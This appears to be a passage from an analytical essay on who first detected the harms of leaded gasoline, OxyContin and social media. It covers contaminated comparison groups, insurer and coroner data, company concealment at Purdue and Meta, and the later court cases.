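He argued that because everyone he tested had lead in their bodies, its presence there was natural, and that this amount was therefore harmless. Neither conclusion follows, since everyone he tested might have absorbed lead from human activity, and even a natural substance can do harm.

In his late-1960s essay *Lead Pollution*, the geochemist Clair Patterson recalls that leading specialists claimed in the 1920s that people had no lead in their bodies unless industry had put it there. Kehoe used more sensitive methods and found lead in ordinary people, which other investigators confirmed. Proving the experts wrong earned him a reputation that made his explanation for the lead harder to challenge.

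### What a contaminated comparison group hides

If each unit of exposure does the same damage, and the groups are otherwise alike, a study will find:

measured difference = effect per unit × (exposure of the exposed group − exposure of the comparison group)

A study that compares two equally exposed groups will therefore find no difference, however harmful the substance is. Testing more people doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the difference between the groups, not of the harm to both.

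Patterson told a Senate committee in 1966 that people in American cities had about 0.17 parts per million of lead in their blood, compared with 0.11 outside cities. He estimated that the natural level was below 0.01. Suppose, for illustration, that every 0.01 parts per million costs a person half an IQ point. A study of city residents would then find very different effects depending on the comparison group:

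| Comparison group | Its blood lead (ppm) | Difference from city residents (ppm) | Measured loss of IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with natural levels | 0.01 | 0.16 | 8 points |
| People outside cities | 0.11 | 0.06 | 3 points |
| A slightly cleaner city | 0.15 | 0.02 | 1 point |
| Other residents of the same city | 0.17 | 0 | None |

City residents have lost eight points in every row. A researcher who compared them with country people would miss more than 60% of the loss, and one who compared them with their neighbours would miss all of it.

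The true effect was probably worse than this. Needleman and Gee cite a pooled analysis of seven groups of children, in which a rise in blood lead from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre (about 0.1 parts per million) was associated with a loss of six IQ points, and the next 10 micrograms with a considerably smaller loss. A comparison with children who already had the first 10 micrograms in their blood would therefore leave out the worst part of the harm. Anyone studying the effects of AI could face the same difficulty once nearly everybody is exposed to it.

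### A geochemist with a clean laboratory

Patterson, who worked at the California Institute of Technology, measured lead to date the Earth, not to study health. He arrived at an age of about 4.5 billion years by measuring isotopes, which are forms of an element with different masses. Some lead isotopes form when uranium and thorium decay, so their amounts in a rock indicate its age. His samples held only millionths of a gram of lead, so stray lead from the air or the chemicals could ruin a measurement.

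To keep lead out of his samples, Patterson built a chamber with filtered air, where researchers wore gowns and masks and purified the water and chemicals. Kehoe's instruments, chemicals and laboratory air all contained lead, which raised every reading and blurred the differences between samples. Patterson needed to know where his contamination came from, and he found that industry had spread lead over the whole planet.

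Patterson then looked for the unexposed samples that Kehoe had failed to find. Greenland's snow builds up in yearly layers, and each layer shows how much lead was in the air when it fell. By his account, the snow already held 25 times the natural amount of lead at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The figure rose to 150 times over the next two centuries and then tripled in about 20 years from 1940. He also studied mummies from before the Iron Age and tuna from deep in the Pacific, which were brought up with great care to avoid contamination.

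In 1965 Patterson published *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, which distinguished typical lead levels from natural ones. Kehoe had used "normal" for both. A typical level is what most people now have, while a natural level is what they would have had without human contamination. Patterson put the typical American's blood lead at 0.25 parts per million, higher than the city figure he later gave the Senate. The 1965 figure was at least 25 times his estimate of the natural level and nearly a third of the 0.8 parts per million usually found in classical lead poisoning. He inferred that the average American was probably already suffering some harm.

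His estimate of the natural level was indirect. He calculated it partly from how plants and animals take up related metals, and he had no unexposed living people to test. A critic in 1965 could fairly have asked for more evidence.

The journal sent the paper to Kehoe for review. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field and recommended publication so that readers could see Patterson's faults. He granted that people had altered the mineral composition of the Earth and of their own bodies, but wrote that the body could apparently cope with the change in lead. Needleman objects that a few thousand years of exposure was far too little time for humans to evolve a defence.

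### The Senate hearings and what followed

In 1966 Kehoe and Patterson testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on pollution. Kehoe said there was no evidence that leaded gasoline had endangered public health, and that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". He also said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased, despite decades of growing traffic. Needleman notes that the early samples had come disproportionately from industrial sites, which could have produced an apparent decline. Patterson testified a week later and cited a different sampling network that showed an increase in the same city.

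Kehoe and Patterson also disagreed about what lead poisoning was. Kehoe treated it as a condition a person either had or didn't, and counted people below a high limit as healthy. Patterson told the senators that harm rises continuously with exposure and that classical poisoning is only the extreme form of that harm.

California's health officials had evidence of lead exposure from gasoline for at least two years before an outsider made them reconsider it. A 1965 report by their department, the Public Health Service and the lead industry had found no cause for concern. Patterson persuaded the state's governor to have the department look again, and in 1967 it reversed its position on the same data, accepting that leaded gasoline had raised the blood lead of people in cities.

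Patterson lost research funding because of his intervention. By his account, visitors from Ethyl offered him research money for results favorable to the company, and he refused. The Public Health Service then declined to renew a long-standing contract, and the American Petroleum Institute cancelled its support. Some trustees of his university also tried to have him dismissed. Much of this comes from Patterson's 1992 letter to Needleman, but he had already mentioned the lost petroleum money in his essay from the 1960s.

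When the National Academy of Sciences appointed a panel on airborne lead in 1970, it left Patterson out and had industry scientists write parts of the report. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined to base its health assessment on that report because so many contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries.

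### Needleman's teeth

Patterson had shown that people carried far more lead than was natural, but not that it was harming them. Herbert Needleman, a physician, tested whether lead was harming children. His study, published in 1979, measured lead in milk teeth, which store it for years, whereas lead in blood mostly reflects recent exposure. Needleman was hardly a neutral observer of the lead industry, and he later wrote the 1998 article on Patterson and Kehoe and co-wrote the chapter with Gee.

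Needleman's team collected teeth from more than 2,000 children and compared 58 children with high lead levels to 100 with low levels. None had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test, and none of 39 other factors, such as the parents' education, explained the gap. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, also reported more attention and behaviour problems the more lead children had in their teeth.

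This design allowed researchers to study a population in which everyone was exposed. Kehoe had sorted people by job or village and assumed one group was unexposed. Needleman measured each child's exposure and compared the children with the most and least lead, which made the difference in the formula as large as possible. Even those with the least lead had some, so the study probably understated the total harm.

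The industry dismissed a loss of about five IQ points as small. A parent or teacher would find it almost impossible to notice in one child, but it matters a great deal across a population. If average IQ falls from 100 to 95 and the spread stays the same, the share of children below 70 roughly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1%.

In 1991 two psychologists accused Needleman of scientific misconduct in selecting and analysing his data. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh, where he worked, found in 1992 that he had not committed misconduct. Needleman (2008), in *The Case of Deborah Rice*, describes such charges as a common risk for researchers who find that a profitable compound is dangerous. The case against lead doesn't depend on his 1979 study, since the pooled analysis of seven groups of children supports the same conclusion.

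Researchers had a less exposed comparison group only after governments began removing lead from gasoline. The EPA ordered reductions on health grounds in 1973, and carmakers also needed unleaded fuel because lead ruined their new catalytic converters. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American gasoline fell by half and average blood lead fell by 37%. Average blood lead in American children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000, although the removal of lead from paint and food cans also contributed. Researchers could then compare exposed children with children whose blood lead was below 1 microgram per decilitre, and so found damage at levels that doctors had once considered safe.

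### Who was outside what

Non-use explains almost nothing in this case. The sources don't record whether the main detectors drove cars, and exhaust reached people who did not.

| Person | Uses it? | Exposed? | Depends on it? | Sees the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at the plants | Not recorded | Yes, heavily | Yes, for wages | Colleagues' illnesses |
| Mansfield Clark | Not recorded | Yes, once it was on sale | No | Reports of early poisonings |
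| Henderson | Not recorded | Yes | Had a contract with Standard Oil, then lost it | In part |
| Hamilton | Not recorded | Yes | No | Cases from many lead industries |
| Patterson | Not recorded | Yes | Partly, oil money supported his research | His own measurements |
| Needleman | Not recorded | Yes | No, public funds | His own measurements |

Patterson was an outsider to toxicology and to Kehoe's laboratory, but he was exposed to lead himself, and the petroleum industry had helped pay for his research. His advantages were a method that toxicologists lacked and a habit of trying to explain stray lead. Henderson and Hamilton, the critics of 1925, knew a great deal about industrial poisons and predicted the harm 40 years before Patterson documented the contamination. Neither Patterson's knowledge nor theirs came from avoiding cars.

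Some people on the industry's side had noticed the danger too. Hayhurst, a paid consultant to Ethyl, publicly vouched for leaded gasoline. But six days before the conference he wrote privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to stop the public's use of lead, though he feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote that he was convinced there was some hazard and asked that his remarks be kept confidential. In 1924 Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters, about a year after he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

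These men kept quiet about a danger they had at least partly seen. Kehoe may not have seen it, since he was as confident in his letter to the journal's editor as he was before the Senate. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether someone is hiding a danger or has failed to see it, and historians can do so here only because the private letters survived.

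## Prescription opioids: who noticed the deaths

Private papers about OxyContin have also survived, because prosecutors and state lawyers collected them for court cases. OxyContin is an opioid, a painkiller that acts like morphine. Opioids relieve severe pain, but they are addictive, and too large a dose can stop a person breathing. Purdue Pharma, an American company owned by the Sackler family, began selling OxyContin in 1996 as a tablet that releases its active ingredient, oxycodone, over 12 hours. Anyone who crushed the tablet could snort or inject the whole dose at once. Meier (2018) reported in *Origins of an Epidemic* that more than 200,000 Americans had died over two decades from overdoses involving prescription opioids.

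In one respect, deaths from prescription opioids were easier to detect than the effects of lead. Most people were not taking opioids, so researchers had a comparison group, and every death produced a death certificate. But the evidence was scattered. Drug dealers knew the street price, police knew about the robberies, coroners knew who had died, and insurers knew who had a prescription.

### A timeline, 1996 to 2001

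Most of what outsiders know about the information Purdue had early on comes from a confidential report that federal prosecutors wrote in 2006 and Meier later described. The Senate HELP Committee's *OxyContin* (2002) is the record of a hearing where local witnesses testified. *OxyContin Diversion and Abuse* (2001), a Department of Justice intelligence bulletin, collected reports from coroners, police and local newspapers. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, describes an internal Purdue email chain.

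| Date | Who knew what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | Richard Sackler and Purdue's chief lawyer receive an article on how drug abusers extract morphine from MS Contin, the company's older slow-release opioid | Meier |
| January 1997 | Purdue's sales team reports that Merck-Medco, which manages drug benefits, is warning doctors that chronic pain patients might abuse OxyContin | Worst Pills, Best Pills |
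| 1997–1999 | Purdue's sales staff use the words "street value", "crush" or "snort" in 117 notes on visits to doctors and other medical professionals | Meier |
| 1998 | Researchers in Vancouver find that MS Contin has the highest street price of any prescription opioid | Meier |
| 1999 | Purdue staff exchange emails about OxyContin abuse | Meier |
| About 1999 | Art Van Zee, a doctor in Lee County, Virginia, sees addiction to OxyContin rising fast | Senate HELP Committee |
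| 1999 | The US attorney's office in Maine notices a ninefold rise in seizures and arrests involving OxyContin and similar drugs | Senate HELP Committee |
| Early 2000 | Maine's US attorney, Jay McCloskey, issues an alert | Meier |
| 2000 | The coroner of Pike County, Kentucky, reports 19 deaths related to OxyContin | Department of Justice |
| October 2001 | Federal drug officials link OxyContin to 282 deaths over 19 months | Senate HELP Committee |

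Purdue is unusually well documented because it was sued so often. Others may have noticed the problem just as early but left no record.

### Doctors, police and coroners in small towns

Van Zee had practised for 25 years as a general physician in St. Charles, a small coal-mining town. He had treated many of the addicted young people as babies, along with their parents and grandparents, so he could see what was happening to whole families, including people who had never asked him for a painkiller. He told the senators that most of the new addicts he saw were young people who had taken OxyContin for fun.

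He also had survey, clinic and sales data. In a May 2000 survey, 20% of the county's final-year school students said they had used OxyContin. That spring, a clinic three hours away opened a programme to treat opioid addiction. It expected about 12 patients in a year, based on earlier rates of heroin addiction, but had 254 within eight months, about 90% of them dependent on OxyContin. Federal sales figures showed that Lee County's OxyContin consumption per person was more than six times the national average.

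McCloskey met residents of Washington County, Maine, to discuss painkiller abuse. Nancy Green, a nurse-midwife who attended, dated the meeting to October 1999, although other details in her statement suggest October 2000. She was soon caring for six pregnant women addicted to prescription drugs. Virginia's state police received 13 complaints about the illegal supply of OxyContin in 1997 and more than 300 in 2000. After a series of robberies, some pharmacies in another Virginia county stopped selling the drug and put up signs saying so.

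These witnesses knew from long experience what was usual in their area, which gave them a rough comparison group. A police officer who had recorded 13 complaints in one year could tell that 300 was a lot. But the senators invited them because their areas had a serious problem, so their testimony can't show how often such alarms are false.

### The first national count

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) asked 775 medical examiners for their reports on deaths in 2000 and 2001 that involved oxycodone. By February 2002 it had 949 usable reports. It classed 146 deaths as "verified" OxyContin cases because someone had found OxyContin tablets or a prescription, or a credible witness had reported that the person took the drug. It classed another 318 as "likely", for a total of 464, because the body contained oxycodone but neither acetaminophen nor aspirin, which manufacturers mix into many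 other oxycodone pills.

The second category is less certain. OxyContin accounted for about 81% of prescriptions for pills that contained only oxycodone, so if deaths were proportional to prescriptions, about 59 of the 318 would have involved another product. But someone who died after taking OxyContin and an ordinary acetaminophen tablet could have been counted among the undetermined deaths. Most of the dead had also taken other drugs, and more than 40% had taken a Valium-type sedative.

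The DEA's count showed that many people were dying with OxyContin in their bodies, but it could not show whether the rate was rising or how many of the dead were taking a drug their own doctor had prescribed.

### Two studies that measured the problem

Washington State's workers' compensation agency insures workers against injuries on the job. In *Opioid dosing trends and mortality in Washington State workers' compensation* (2005), its medical director, Gary Franklin, and colleagues combined the agency's prescription data with death certificates and identified 32 accidental deaths related to prescription opioids. According to the CDC's *Opioids and Workers' Compensation*, the workers who died had received opioids for injuries such as low back pain and carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful condition of the wrist. More than half had prescriptions for the most tightly controlled class of medical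 opioids.

In a letter to doctors, reported by the workplace safety magazine EHS Today, the agency said the average daily dose had also risen, from the equivalent of 80 milligrams of morphine in 1997 to more than 130 in 2001. The agency attributed as many as 40 to 60 deaths between 1995 and 2003 to the misuse or overuse of prescribed opioids. Even 60 deaths are too few to reliably estimate how the risk of death changes with the dose, and injured workers are not typical of all patients.

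Franklin later said in the University of Washington's *Opioids and injured workers* that "we reported the nation's first deaths from prescription opioids". This is not literally true, because the coroner in Pike County had reported deaths about five years earlier, and the letter to doctors that Franklin co-signed cited the DEA's count of 464 deaths. *Oxycodone involvement in drug abuse deaths* (2003) used 1,243 cases, collected from August 1999 onwards, in which a medical examiner or coroner believed that oxycodone was involved. Franklin's team may have been the first to show accidental deaths in a group of patients whose prescriptions were all on record, which made the deaths harder to blame on thieves and drug dealers.

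In *Increasing deaths from opioid analgesics in the United States* (2006), Paulozzi, Budnitz and Xi of the CDC, the federal public health agency, compared all American death certificates with the DEA's records of opioid sales. Death certificates listed prescription opioids in 2,891 poisonings in 1999 and 5,528 in 2002, a rise of 91%. Over the same three years, deaths involving heroin rose by 12% and deaths involving cocaine by 23%. By 2002, prescription opioids were involved in more deaths than either drug.

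They then checked whether poisonings from each type of opioid had grown in line with its sales:

| Type of opioid | Rise in poisonings, 1999–2002 | Rise in sales, 1999–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone, hydrocodone, morphine and similar drugs | 57% | 70% |
| Fentanyl and meperidine | 104% | 118% |
| Methadone | 213% | 175% through pharmacies and similar outlets, 43% through addiction clinics |

The methadone figures are the most informative, because doctors prescribe the drug both for pain and to treat heroin addiction. Growth in methadone deaths tracked sales for pain treatment much more closely than the supply to addiction clinics, which suggests that the clinics were not the source of the problem.

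This design can't link any particular death to a prescription. Paulozzi and colleagues thought many of the dead had abused opioids, because most were middle-aged men and chronic pain is more common among women and older people. Medical examiners in some states had found that most victims had a history of substance abuse and no prescription for the drug that killed them. The CDC team also couldn't rule out that some victims would otherwise have died from heroin, or that examiners had begun to list opioids at lower blood levels.

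Franklin's team knew that the dead were patients but had only a few dozen cases. Paulozzi's team had thousands of deaths but did not know which of the dead had been patients. Their samples suggest that the victims included both patients and people who took other people's pills, so anyone who looked at only one group would have missed part of the harm.

### Why a payer could see what doctors missed

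Suppose one in 1,000 long-term opioid patients dies of an overdose each year. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect one death every 50 years, or one every 25 years if the risk doubled. No doctor could notice that change from experience. An insurer with 10,000 such patients would expect 10 deaths a year, or 20 if the risk doubled. If the risk had not changed, 20 or more deaths would occur in only about one year in 300.

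Doctors also received misleading feedback. A patient who died stopped coming to appointments, and the doctor might never learn why, while the patients who returned were alive and often grateful. Doctors who judged the drug by the patients they still saw could therefore underestimate its harm. A doctor who began to worry might ask the company for advice. In February 2001 an Ohio doctor told a Purdue salesman that colleagues were criticising how much OxyContin he prescribed, according to the Media Awareness Project's *Inside A Painkiller's Sales Pitch*. The salesman assured him that he was doing the right thing. Police were already looking into the doctor as a major source of illegal pills.

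An agency that pays for both treatment and disability has a financial reason to look for harm, much like the insurers who grew wary of asbestos. But it also saves money by rejecting expensive drugs, which may make it quicker to raise an alarm. According to Pharmafile, Richard Sackler likewise suggested in 1997 that Merck-Medco's objection about addiction might be just a "convenient" way to say no, and that a convincing presentation could overcome it. His suspicion was reasonable, but it was a reason to check Merck-Medco's evidence, which a presentation would not have done.

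Having the right records was not enough for an early warning. The Washington study covered prescriptions from 1996 but came out nine years later, because someone first had to think of combining those records with death certificates. The agency could then act on its findings. The state introduced dosing guidelines by 2007, and the agency later stopped paying for opioids if an injured worker had not improved after six weeks.

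### Why specialists and regulators were slow

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, allowed OxyContin's original label to make the unusual claim that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug" (Marketplace, 2017). Meier reports that the claim rested on a theory that drug abusers prefer a faster hit, and that no clinical trial supported it. An internal Purdue report said the claim was valuable enough to be the drug's "principal selling tool". The label also warned patients not to crush the tablets, and the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, later noted that this warning may have inadvertently shown abusers how to misuse them.

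The evidence that opioids carried little risk of addiction was weak and often came from people with a stake in the answer. *Studies downplayed risks of OxyContin* (Bangor Daily News, 2013), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, describes how the FDA and medical journals accepted studies that found minimal risk, while state medical boards relaxed their prescribing rules. Purdue or other drug manufacturers had supported many of those studies. Because the FDA, the journals and the boards all relied on this research, their agreement added little evidence that the risk was low.

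Russell Portenoy, a leading specialist and prominent advocate of opioid treatment, was more cautious. His 1996 review, which Van Zee quoted, found that the data did not support "doctrinaire pronouncements" on opioids for chronic pain not caused by cancer. Portenoy thought doctors could still prescribe them with careful monitoring while researchers carried out proper trials.

Specialists also had a good reason to want strong evidence before raising an alarm, because a false alarm about opioids would mean more untreated pain for patients who already had trouble getting treatment. Richard Payne, who ran the pain service at a New York cancer hospital, told the senators that 46% of patients with cancer pain in one study had received too little treatment, and that patients from minority groups were at least three times as likely to be undertreated. In New York City, 72% of pharmacies in white neighbourhoods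 stocked opioids, compared with 25% in poor and non-white ones.

Payne said that people abused OxyContin because it was so widely prescribed, and that there was little evidence that oxycodone was inherently more prone to abuse than morphine. Van Zee wanted Purdue to recall the drug until it could make a version harder to abuse, and argued that equally effective painkillers were available. The national figures partly support both men. Deaths rose with sales for several kinds of opioid, as Payne's argument would suggest, so recalling OxyContin alone would have left much of the problem. But if deaths rise with sales, a company that heavily promotes a drug for back pain increases deaths, even if the drug is no more dangerous than morphine.

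Some of the reassurance also came from out-of-date figures. The Department of Justice's bulletin cites a study, published in April 2000, which found that medical use of oxycodone grew by 23% from 1990 to 1996 without a matching rise in abuse. OxyContin went on sale only in 1996, the last year the study covered. The bulletin also reported that medical examiners' mentions of oxycodone rose by 93% between 1997 and 1998, but it still said that addiction was rare among patients under a qualified doctor's care.

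### What users and families noticed

People who abused opioids were among the first to know that slow-release tablets were attractive because each one held so much of the drug. A Purdue researcher found mentions of MS Contin in online discussions among drug users in 1996. For the Vancouver study, researchers interviewed dealers and drug abusers and learned that a tablet costing $1 at a pharmacy could sell for up to $40 on the street. These users were well informed, but they were describing something they wanted, so their messages would not have read as complaints.

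Users were less well informed about the danger. One of Green's patients snorted OxyContin while she was pregnant because friends had told her a legal prescription drug was safer and would not affect the baby. Her baby went through withdrawal after birth. Paulozzi and colleagues suggest that some users did not realise that opioids slow breathing, and that others took another dose because the first seemed slow to work.

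Many patients sincerely praised the drug. CASW's *What Happened to the Poster Children of OxyContin?* traced seven people who had appeared in a promotional video 14 years earlier. Two had died while abusing opioids, and a third had become addicted but managed to stop. Three still said the drug had helped them, and the seventh declined to answer questions. All their testimonials may have been true at the time, but some of the harm came later.

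According to KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma's Sales Pitch Downplayed Risks Of Opioid Addiction*, a company pamphlet told patients that addiction meant using a drug to get high, whereas they were taking theirs for medical purposes. By this definition, patients who took the tablets for pain could not be addicted, however hard they found it to stop, and any who worried that they were addicted had to be wrong. Kehoe had similarly defined lead below a certain level as harmless.

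Families saw the damage first-hand. One family in Maine had their daughter arrested after she stole a Bible they had owned for more than a century and sold it for drug money. Marianne Skolek told senators in the *Testimony of Marianne Skolek* (2007) that her daughter Jill, aged 29, died in April 2002, three months after a doctor prescribed OxyContin. But each family saw only one case, often with other drugs involved, and could not tell whether such deaths were becoming more common. People could also easily blame the addict's character, and the police often treated these cases as crimes. Families' accounts became useful evidence only when a midwife, a coroner or a local newspaper brought several together.

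| Person | Uses it? | Exposed? | Depends on it? | Sees the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who crushed the tablets | Yes | Yes | Some sold it | Street prices and their own experience |
| Van Zee and Green | Not recorded | Through their patients | No | Local cases |
| McCloskey and the police | Not recorded | Through local crime | No | Arrests and seizures |
| Franklin | Not recorded | Not recorded | No, his agency paid for it | Prescriptions and deaths |
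| Paulozzi and colleagues | Not recorded | Not recorded | No | National deaths and sales |
| Purdue's sales staff | Not recorded | Not recorded | Yes, for pay and bonuses | Doctors' reports |

Most of the people who noticed the harm were probably not taking OxyContin, but neither were most Americans, so this is weak evidence that non-use helped them notice it. Independence from the drug's makers better explains who went public, though it was not essential. Brian Goldman, a Canadian doctor who was then a paid speaker for Purdue, wrote in 1998 that the Vancouver findings "should ring alarm bells".

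### What Purdue knew

Purdue maintains that it learned of OxyContin's growing abuse only in early 2000, from the alert in Maine. Paul Goldenheim, its top medical officer, testified in 2001 that during the drug's first four years "we did not hear of any particular problem". The prosecutors concluded that this was untrue. *JUST UNSEALED* (Posner, 2020) reports that their memorandum found that senior executives knew of the abuse within months of the drug's launch.

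Some of the evidence is weaker than it appears. Several of the early warnings were about MS Contin. The 117 sales notes cover three years of visits, and it is unclear how many notes the staff wrote in total, or how many of the 117 mentioned crushing only because a doctor had asked about it.

The messages from 1999 are much harder to dismiss. Company officials learned of a call to a pharmacy that described OxyContin as "the hottest thing on the street". A drug investigator near Cincinnati wrote that he was still seeing abuse increase, and someone forwarded his message to Howard Udell, Purdue's chief lawyer. A salesman in Florida wrote, "I feel like we have a credibility problem with our product." Whatever individual executives believed, Purdue had certainly heard of a problem by then.

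An organisation can receive such reports and still fail to understand them. When a colleague proposed a crisis plan in late 1999, Michael Friedman, a senior executive who later ran the company, replied that he didn't want to overreact and that there was no repetitive pattern. He may have believed this, just as NASA's managers came to accept damaged seals. In June 2000 the head of marketing recalled in an email that he used to hear about MS Contin abuse "all the time and from everywhere". Friedman forwarded the email to Udell and asked, "You want all this chat on email?" His question suggests he was worried about leaving a record, but it doesn't show what he had believed in 1999.

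Purdue's handling of the Vancouver study is better evidence of concealment. Purdue did not send the study to the FDA or tell its sales staff about it, and one sales official testified that the company gave him an older survey with the opposite conclusion to show to doctors. A company that had failed to notice the danger would have no reason to treat favourable and unfavourable research differently. Purdue's spokesman replied that the company had no duty to report the study, which was small, and that people already knew morphine could be abused.

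No court decided what the executives knew. Prosecutors wanted to charge three of them with felonies, but senior Justice Department officials did not support this. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misrepresenting the drug's risks, and the three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser charge that did not accuse them of personal wrongdoing. A lawyer for Goldenheim said nobody had concealed anything.

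The people who compiled national death statistics could not see the harm because, until 1999, the codes for poisoning deaths put heroin and prescription opioids in the same category. Even an honest and careful analyst could not have separated them. New codes solved that problem, but better statistics would not have revealed what was in Purdue's emails. When Kentucky settled its own case against the company, the state's attorney general agreed to destroy or return 17 million documents, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Kentucky Opioid Litigation Documents*. Some copies remained under seal at the courthouse in Pike County, where the coroner had counted 19 deaths in 2000. The news organisation STAT asked the court to release them in 2016, and they became public in 2019.

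## Social media: users, internal researchers and outside critics

Researchers still disagree about whether social media harms the average teenager, and there is no record comparable to the death certificates that left no doubt that prescription opioids killed people. Asking who detected that harm first assumes that the harm is real, so the dispute matters as much as the list of early warnings. Some other harms are much better established, such as the spread of incitement to violence on Facebook in Myanmar.

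### The early warnings

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a report that warned of "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spend a great deal of time on social media. The report suggested that the intensity of life online might bring on depression in some teenagers. There was little research to go on, and pediatricians see troubled patients but not how many heavy users are well. Two years later, a study of 190 university students found no link between social media use and depression. The warning may still have been right, since 190 people are far too few to reveal a small effect.

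Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, had a better idea of what was usual because she compared generations, using surveys that ask American school students the same questions every year. She noticed abrupt changes in teenagers' behaviour and mood from about 2012. In 2017 she blamed smartphones and social media, partly because smartphones had become common at about the time the changes began. But earlier teenagers' lives differed in many other ways too. Twenge had also warned of growing narcissism among young Americans, which other psychologists did not find when they used different samples. That doesn't make her wrong about phones, but a list of vindicated warnings would leave out the one about narcissism.

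For many people in Myanmar, Facebook was practically the whole internet. From 2013, activists and researchers who knew the country told the company that hatred of Muslims, especially the Rohingya minority, was spreading on the site. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told an interviewer that the company's systems had detected messages inciting violence there the previous year. Six civil-society groups from Myanmar replied in an open letter that they had found the messages themselves and reported them to the company days after the messages began to circulate.

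These groups were outside the company but used its product. The messages were sent through Facebook's private messaging service, where a non-user could not have seen them. The groups also understood Burmese, whereas in early 2015 the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts, according to Reuters. Facebook accepted in late 2018 that it had done too little to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

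Two of the best-known critics worked for Facebook, now called Meta, which also owns Instagram. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021, and the Wall Street Journal used them for a series of reports. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how those reports led to an investigation by a group of state attorneys general. The findings Haugen made public came from Meta's own researchers, who had discovered them mostly by asking users.

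Arturo Béjar, an engineering director until 2015, came back as a consultant in 2019, after learning that his teenage daughter and her friends were receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram. In his account, the girls who used Instagram were therefore the first to detect the harm.

### What Meta's own research found

According to one internal presentation, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure came from girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32% of whom said Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that the same research covered 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. Among girls who struggled with each of the other 11, more said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Meta also said that some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers.

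Meta was right that such surveys can't establish Instagram's effect on anyone, because the girls were guessing how they would have felt without it. But this objection applies equally to the 11 favourable answers. The surveys do show that many users believed the product was hurting them, and that the company knew they believed it.

Béjar helped to design a survey that asked Instagram users about their experiences in the previous seven days. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances. In an email to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021, Béjar wrote that 51% of users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week, that only 1% of those users had reported it, and that 2% of those reports led Instagram to remove anything. By these figures, someone who relied on complaints would have missed 99% of the bad experiences that users had noticed.

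In 2020 Meta also ran a study known as Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. The study became public in November 2025 through a court filing by school districts suing several social media companies. According to Fast Company, people who stopped "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison". Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The lawsuit alleges that Meta then lied to Congress about what it knew.

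Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different reason for ending the study. He said it was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", in which people feel better because they expect to. He said the pilot failed to do so and found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. Fast Company reports that some Meta staff had rejected the idea that press coverage explained the findings. The filing quotes a researcher who wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee compared keeping quiet about the results to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

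Expectation effects are a serious problem, because people who take a break from Facebook know they are doing so. But the pattern Stone described is as consistent with accurate self-knowledge as with a placebo effect. If Facebook makes some users unhappy and they are aware of it, they will believe that it is bad for them and will also feel better without it.

The plaintiffs' lawyers chose which messages to quote, and the filing is weaker evidence of concealment than Purdue's handling of the Vancouver study. In the same year as Project Mercury, Meta took part in a much larger experiment with university researchers and agreed that it could not block publication. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reported a result unfavourable to the company, though more than four years after the experiment ended. A firm determined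 to hide all such findings would be unlikely to have signed that agreement. But the agreement doesn't explain why Meta didn't publish the pilot's results with a warning about expectation effects.

| Person | Uses it? | Exposed? | Depends on it? | Sees the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors of 2011 | Not recorded | Through their patients | No | Patients and a few studies |
| Twenge | Not recorded | Not recorded | No | National surveys of teenagers |
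| Myanmar's civil-society groups | Yes | Yes | For reaching the public | Posts and messages in Burmese |
| Haugen | Probably | Probably | Yes, until she left | Internal research |
| Béjar | Probably, and his daughter did | Through his daughter | Yes, as an employee and consultant | Internal surveys |
| Meta's researchers | Probably | Probably | Yes, for wages | Surveys and experiments |

Avoiding social media doesn't explain any of these discoveries. A non-user's clearest advantage would be a life unaffected by social media, and none of these people is known to have had one. Independence from the company matters more, but mainly for making evidence public. Meta's researchers produced some of the most detailed evidence while they depended on the company, and the public learned of it from people who had left or from lawyers who could demand documents.

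### What the juries decided

American juries have since accepted some of the critics' case. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found against Meta in the state's case over children's safety. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, now a young woman, who said she had become addicted to the platforms when she was young (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

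Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later.

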